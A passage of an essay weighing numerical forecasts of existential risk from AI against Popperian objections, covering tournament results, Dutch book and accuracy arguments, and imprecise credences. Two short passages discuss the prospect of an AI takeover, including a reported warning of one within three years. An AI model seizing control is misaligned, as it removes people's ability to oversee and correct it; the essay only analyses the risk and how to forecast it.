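Ord's 10% isn't directly comparable because it covers more outcomes and a slightly longer period. All three sources rank AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction or worse. But Ord's estimate for AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' median for AI is only about five times their median for nuclear war.

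The medians also hide wide disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart. They also read the forecasters' reasons, hoping for quantitative models, but found speculation, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold.

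The forecasts weren't arbitrary in the sense of ignoring reasons. Among superforecasters who answered a later survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, and it rose, as one would expect, to 1% assuming artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. However, a separate survey of the public, described in a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, is more damaging to the numbers. People who gave their answers as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, produced estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the institute thought that superforecasters and experts would be less susceptible. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could still be large.

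The tournament was also a fair test of whether argument can bring such numbers closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that in four months neither side materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence, but less puzzling if the participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, with little risk that the outcome would embarrass them.

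The forecasters' records are another possible basis for trusting the numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across that result and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

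I wouldn't give the gap much weight, because all four outcomes depend on how fast AI improved, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend.

More importantly for Ord, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about long-run risk. According to a passage quoted in the Forecasting Research Institute discussion, the participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, which at least partly explains the weak correlation. If both sides expect the same things to happen over the next few years, the outcomes can't show which side is right about 2100.

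A follow-up by the Forecasting Research Institute tried to avoid this problem. It brought together 22 people. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This seems a better use of forecasting than collecting more median estimates, and Chugg, who wants people to discuss reasons, could accept most of it.

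### Better forecasters and a nearer warning

Forecasting has improved a good deal since the debate, mainly because machines now do it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported a similar result on another test, though it extrapolated from human forecasts made in 2024.

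These results support Shapira's claim in the debate that a single AI could forecast about as well as a crowd of experts, but they don't show that it could forecast any further ahead. In the spring round at Metaculus, all the questions resolved between January and May 2026, and typical ones were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. A bot can build an excellent calibration record by answering thousands of such questions, but the record would only measure its calibration on questions of that kind.

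Some warnings about AI now concern a much shorter period than Ord's. *Forbes Australia* reported that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Three years is well within the ten-year limit that Masrani took from Tetlock, and within the longer of the two limits he took from the forum post. To object to this warning, he would have to argue instead that the outcome depends on future knowledge or that nothing like it has happened before.

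Christiano also gave no number, so he kept to Masrani's rule, but this makes his warning harder to check. If no takeover has happened by the end of 2029, that would count against a forecast of 60% much more than against one of 10%, and "high" could cover both. The warning is also hard to compare with other forecasts. If "high" meant even 10%, it would be a thousand times the superforecasters' 0.01% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. But their definition of catastrophe required the death of a tenth of humanity, which a takeover needn't cause, and they made that forecast in 2022, before AI progress surprised them.

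### A case against the numbers that doesn't need Popper

Narayanan and Kapoor reach much of Masrani's conclusion for different reasons. They largely agree with Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event, and call their own argument empirical. They argue that governments shouldn't rely on forecasts of existential risk from AI because these forecasts have no reference class and no tested theory behind them. They don't object to such forecasts in academic work, and think companies may find them useful. Better evidence could in theory change their minds, whereas on Masrani's Popperian argument no amount of data on past technology would be enough.

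Their standard comes partly from a political principle. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, must give them a justification that reasonable people can't simply reject, and a forecaster's hunch isn't one.

They also argue that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare events are accurate. If two forecasters know the true probability of everything they are asked about, but one never gives an estimate below 1%, that forecaster will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, detecting this flaw would take around a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and around a trillion with the Brier score.

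Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of error undetectable. It is hard to see because very few of the questions are about rare events. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 500 independent one-in-a-million events, they would expect about five to happen, but almost certainly none would. Researchers could run that test, but the results would apply to AI only if the 500 events resembled an AI catastrophe, which brings back the problem of the missing reference class.

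Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement about the likelihood of an outcome for which there is no frequency data. A reader asked them why uncertainty shouldn't count for restrictions as well as against them. In the essay, they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, which is a reasonable principle of government but gives no reason to think that the risk is low.

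## Whether a rational person must have numerical credences

Chugg and Masrani want people to discuss existential risks without putting numbers on them. Elliott Thornley replied on the forum that a rational person needs the numbers, and Masrani discusses this reply in *The Credence Assumption*. Thornley thinks people must assign probabilities both to a die landing on 1 and to there being at least 10<sup>16</sup> people in the future, or else they are "vulnerable to getting Dutch-booked and accuracy-dominated".

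### Two ways to lose

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone has a credence of 10% that AI will cause an existential catastrophe and a credence of 95% that it won't. If they bet accordingly, they will pay $0.10 for a ticket worth $1 if the catastrophe happens and $0.95 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they spend $1.05, get back $1, and lose $0.05. If the credences add up to less than 100%, a bookmaker can buy the tickets from them instead. With credences of 10% and 80%, they would sell both tickets for a total of $0.90 and then owe $1.

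Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that this doesn't yet give anyone a reason to obey the rules of probability, because people who obey them might be open to sure losses too. The argument needs a converse theorem, that nobody can make a Dutch book against betting prices that follow the rules. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved it in 1955.

Accuracy domination is a similar result without the money. Each credence gets the same squared penalty as in the Brier score. The person above then does worse than someone with credences of 7.5% and 92.5%, however things turn out:

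| Credences in catastrophe and no catastrophe | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 95% | 1.7125 | 0.0125 |
| 7.5% and 92.5% | 1.71125 | 0.01125 |

The improvement is tiny but certain, and the first person could have worked it out in advance. The general theorem is due to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. *Problems in Bayesian Epistemology* states that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in all cases, and that no coherent set has such an alternative.

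Both results are about coherence, or whether a person's credences fit together. A credence of 10% in catastrophe is coherent if the person's credence in no catastrophe is 90%, and a credence of one in a billion is coherent if the rest goes to no catastrophe. A bookmaker could profit from two people with these credences by buying a ticket that pays $1 in a catastrophe from the second for almost nothing and selling it to the first for ten cents. This requires only that the two people disagree, so it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

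Thornley also wants to rule out very low credences. He considers the hypothesis that humanity spreads into space and 10<sup>24</sup> people exist in the future. A credence below one in a billion would mean being willing to stake £1 billion against the hypothesis to win £2, which he thinks is extremely overconfident. Most people would refuse that bet, but coherence doesn't require them to, so he needs something besides coherence to rule out such credences. A commenter added that Thornley had considered only one side of the bet and should also ask at what odds a person would be equally happy to bet for or against the hypothesis. Someone who can't find such odds may not have a credence in it at all.

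### The credence assumption

Masrani answers that these results apply only to people who have already agreed to treat each belief as a single number. He traces the agreement to a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946. The version Masrani uses, from the philosopher Mark Colyvan, has three assumptions:

1. An agent's belief in any proposition is a real number.
2. The agent's belief in not-P depends only on their belief in P.
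3. The agent's belief in "P and Q" depends only on their belief in P given Q and their belief in Q.

If all three assumptions hold, one can rescale the agent's beliefs to obey the rules of probability. Masrani calls the first the credence assumption and chooses not to make it. Yudkowsky has written that the laws of probability are "laws, not suggestions". Masrani replies that nobody can escape a real law, such as the speed-of-light limit, by dropping an assumption.

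The first assumption is stronger than it looks. Masrani quotes Kevin Van Horn's guide to the theorem, which explains that representing plausibility with single numbers makes any two propositions comparable, so either one is more plausible than the other or they are equally plausible. But someone might have no view on whether an AI catastrophe this century is more or less plausible than a Korean war in the next ten years. Van Horn himself defends the Bayesian view, and in *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* he later announced a new theorem to strengthen the case for it.

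Masrani is wrong to say that Dutch book arguments rest on Cox's theorem. Frank Ramsey gave the original argument in 1926, twenty years before Cox, and its premises are about betting prices. But Masrani's main point holds, because Hájek also says that these arguments assume real-valued credences and can't establish them. Accuracy arguments assume numerical credences too, because they measure how far a person's credences are from the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* presents a single set of credences as only one of several models of belief, and another is a list of what the person believes. So Thornley's reply fails as he stated it, because it works only against people who have numerical credences that are incoherent.

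Mahtani, in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, doubts that the theorems work even against people who have numerical credences, because it is unclear what counts as a guaranteed loss. George Orwell was Eric Blair, and on a standard philosophical account of names he couldn't have been anyone else. A bet that he wasn't Blair therefore loses in every possible world. If losing in every possible world counts as a guaranteed loss, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone who isn't certain that Orwell was Blair, though all they lack is knowledge about Orwell. After considering several other readings, Mahtani concludes that neither theorem can justify any principle of rationality, which is a stronger claim than Masrani needs.

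### Refusing bets and giving ranges

Mauricio thought the real difficulty was that people without credences still have to act. In a comment under *re longtermism a response to the ea forum part 2*, the post announcing Masrani's essay, he wrote that he didn't much care whether beliefs are numbers, but that a person's willingness to bet should be a number. Elsewhere he argued that every decision is effectively a bet, since even going outside is a bet that a meteor won't hit you. Without a consistent threshold, he argued, people will refuse a bet and then accept the same bet on worse terms. He challenged Masrani to name some prices to test this. He later marked the comment as no longer endorsed, but that doesn't affect the argument.

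One answer to the Dutch book argument, which Hájek notes, is that a person who sees a Dutch book coming can turn down all the bets. He also lists cases where the price someone would pay for a bet is a poor guide to their credence, such as when nobody could verify the outcome. Bets on human extinction are an extreme example because, as Shapira said of doom markets, nobody could collect.

Defenders of the argument, such as the philosopher Brian Skyrms, say the bookmaker only illustrates a deeper fault. In the example above, the two tickets together are worth exactly $1, but the buyer values them at $1.05 and so puts two values on the same thing. On this reading, the argument depends less on real bets, but it still applies only to people who have a price for each ticket.

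A person without a single numerical credence may still have an imprecise one, which is a range or, more generally, a set of probability functions. Interest in such models is growing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. In the betting version, the bottom of the range is the highest price at which a person will buy a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and the top is the lowest price at which they will sell one. Someone who would buy the catastrophe ticket for up to 1 cent, sell it for at least 30 cents, and do neither at prices in between has a credence of 1% to 30%.

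Nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose range for everything is 0 to 100%, because they never pay anything for a bet that pays $1, or sell one for less than $1. Less extreme ranges can be safe too. Masrani mentions Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows someone to give 10% support to catastrophe and 20% to no catastrophe, and leave the other 70% uncommitted. Mauricio objected that a Dutch book is still possible because the two figures don't add up to 100%. That is true only if the person would also sell bets at those prices. If they would only buy, they pay $0.30 for the two bets together and are certain to receive $1.

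The philosopher Adam Elga objects that ranges of credence allow foolish choices. Suppose someone offers two bets on a hypothesis, one after the other. The first wins $15 if the hypothesis is true and loses $10 if it is false. The second loses $10 if it is true and wins $15 if it is false, so taking both guarantees $5. Taken alone, the first bet is attractive only with a credence above 40%, and the second only with a credence below 60%. A person whose range is 10% to 90% can therefore justify refusing both and miss the $5. They can avoid this by considering the two bets together, which doesn't require any credence in the hypothesis.

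A range of 1% to 30% would express Ord's uncertainty about AI better than a single figure of 10%. But it wouldn't satisfy Masrani, who could ask what data support the 1% and the 30%.

### Content and probability

Masrani also argues, following Popper, that scientists shouldn't want their theories to be probable. As he explained in the 2024 debate, the content of a statement is everything that follows logically from it. "It is Monday and raining" has more content than "it is Monday" because it also implies something about the weather. It is also less probable. If it rains on 30% of days, including 30% of Mondays, a randomly chosen day has about a 14% chance of being a Monday and about a 4% chance of being a rainy Monday.

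A tautology such as "it is Monday or it isn't" has a probability of 1 but gives no information about the world, while a contradiction implies everything and has a probability of 0. Scientists want bold theories that rule out a great deal, so that an experiment can refute them. Einstein's theory, for example, implies more than Newton's. Masrani concludes that scientists want improbable theories, and that Bayesians, who want probable ones, should prefer tautologies.

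Bayesians accept the arithmetic, but they aim for accurate credences, not high ones. Shapira described the goal as calibrated probabilities for whatever happens next. If a day is chosen at random, 4% is a better credence than 50% that it will be a rainy Monday, and knowing tautologies wouldn't help anyone forecast the weather. Bayesians can also agree with Popper that scientists should spend their time on bold theories, because deciding which theories to investigate is different from deciding how likely they are to be true.

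The argument has little bearing on Ord's 10% in any case, since a danger can be worth preparing for whether or not the theory that predicts it is bold. But it is a useful warning about AI scenarios. A detailed story of an AI takeover has more content than the claim that AI somehow causes a catastrophe, so it must be less likely, even if the details make it more convincing.

Shapira tried to challenge the Popperian preference for claims with more content by using an example. A drunk friend flips an ordinary-looking coin ten times, gets a random-looking mix of heads and tails, and announces that the coin always produces that exact sequence. This claim has far more content than the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Masrani said he would flip the coin again. When Shapira ruled that out, Chugg and Masrani called the claim implausible because they could think of no way for a coin or a thumb to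 produce the same sequence every time. Shapira listed similar reasons, then gave about a 97% chance that the coin was ordinary. Chugg remarked that Shapira had added a number to the reasons, while he and Masrani were giving only the reasons.

The calculation partly supports Chugg. A fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing any particular sequence of ten flips, whereas the friend's coin would certainly produce this one, so the flips favour the friend's claim by a factor of 1,024. But a trick coin might repeat any of 1,024 sequences. If Shapira had no reason beforehand to expect this one, a coin that repeats it started with only 1/1,024 of his credence in trick coins. The two factors cancel, so the flips leave him exactly as sceptical about trick coins as before. Like Chugg's, his scepticism comes from what he knows about coins and drunk friends.

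### Deciding by criticism

Masrani's alternative method for making decisions follows Popper's account of science. In the letters to Mauricio, Masrani recommends inventing several possible actions, with an argument for each, and criticising them as severely as possible, both alone and with other people. The more the decision matters, the longer one repeats this before acting on the idea that has best survived criticism. If several survive, one keeps going. An expected value calculation can be one of the criticisms, and Masrani thinks it is a good one in games like Go, where the options and payoffs are clear and a computer can play as many games as needed.

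The method's main attraction is that it produces new options. When a friend was wondering whether to quit his job, Masrani asked whether he could go part-time, take a leave of absence or change whatever was making him want to leave. A calculation that compared only quitting and staying would have left out these options.

Masrani also argues that nobody can make every decision by maximising expected value. To choose between tea and coffee, a person must first decide which consequences to consider, how likely each is and how much each matters. Making those decisions by the same method would require further decisions, and so on forever. Masrani later accepted that evolution might provide the starting points, and that criticism has a regress of its own, so the regress argument doesn't favour either side.

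Scott Alexander uses an example to argue that people can't avoid probabilities. NASA tells the president that a flying saucer has crossed the moon's orbit and will land in the western United States within a day. There is no statistical model of alien visits, but the president would probably alert the military and wouldn't alert banana plantations. Alexander says this implies that the president judges the aliens more likely to attack than to ask for bananas.

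Masrani replies that the president would think of the banana plan and drop it because it wouldn't accomplish anything, then ask advisers about the rest. This shows that the president doesn't need a number. But dropping the plan for that reason means judging that the aliens probably don't want bananas, so Alexander is right that some judgement of likelihood is involved. Ranking the possibilities by likelihood may be enough to reject the banana plan, but it may not be enough to decide on a military alert that would help against hostile aliens and provoke peaceful ones. The president would then need some idea of how much more likely one kind is than the other, and would have only a day to settle the question through criticism.

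Shapira's test was a bet on the then-upcoming 2024 presidential election. He offered $1,000 against $10 and let Chugg and Masrani choose the side. They were willing to take the bet, and Shapira said that this implied an expected value. Someone who stakes $10 to win $1,000 on Kamala Harris breaks even if her chance of winning is about 1%, so accepting seems to imply a higher credence than that. But Chugg and Masrani could have chosen their side by tossing a coin, which would have given them an even chance of winning whoever was the favourite, so they didn't need a credence about Harris to know that the offer was good.

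Chugg described a better test. If Shapira kept lowering the $1,000, Chugg would at some point no longer want the bet. If he would back Harris to win $15 but no less, his break-even chance would be 40%. Chugg didn't mind calling this an expected value, as long as nobody confused it with one that statisticians calculate from data. He also noted that people differ in how much risk they like, so the 40% wouldn't be a pure measure of belief. Masrani said he knew the race was close because of the polls, which are data. The example shows that a person can act as if they had a rough credence, but it doesn't show where to get one for AI.

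Mauricio's worry about second-best explanations is harder to answer. Masrani said that the best explanation is all we have. Mauricio replied that we also have the second-best, and that ignoring it would be reckless if it implies that we are in serious danger and can do something about it. Masrani answered that explanations can't be averaged, since nobody gets a better theory by averaging quantum mechanics and general relativity. He added that not all explanations can be ranked.

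This misses the point, because Mauricio wanted to weigh the consequences of an action, not blend the theories. A hiker who thinks a mushroom is edible, but knows that a poisonous one looks similar, will leave it alone without blending the two theories about what it is. Masrani's method can reach the same result if someone criticises the plan to eat it by asking what happens if the hiker is wrong. But one can ask that about any plan, so the hiker also needs a way to tell which dangers are likely enough to act on, and "it hasn't been refuted" is too weak a test.

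In a forum discussion of one of Chugg's essays, Mauricio suggested that Chugg and Masrani were discussing how people create knowledge, while their critics were discussing how to use existing knowledge to make decisions. Masrani agreed, but thought the two questions become connected when a philosophy leads people to stop learning. He feared that longtermist donors would stop checking charities' results against expectations.

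Mauricio later compared expected value to altitude in mountaineering. Altitude measures how well climbers are doing, but thinking about it constantly is a poor way to climb. On this view, Masrani has described a method for making decisions but still needs a standard of success. Masrani doesn't want a perfect standard. He imagines an implant that gives its owner perfect instructions every ten seconds, and objects that it would end critical thinking. Mauricio replied that one could object to calculators in much the same way. An imperfect standard would still be useful. If two safety programmes survive every criticism and a government can afford only one, its advisers will have to compare how much harm each is likely to prevent.
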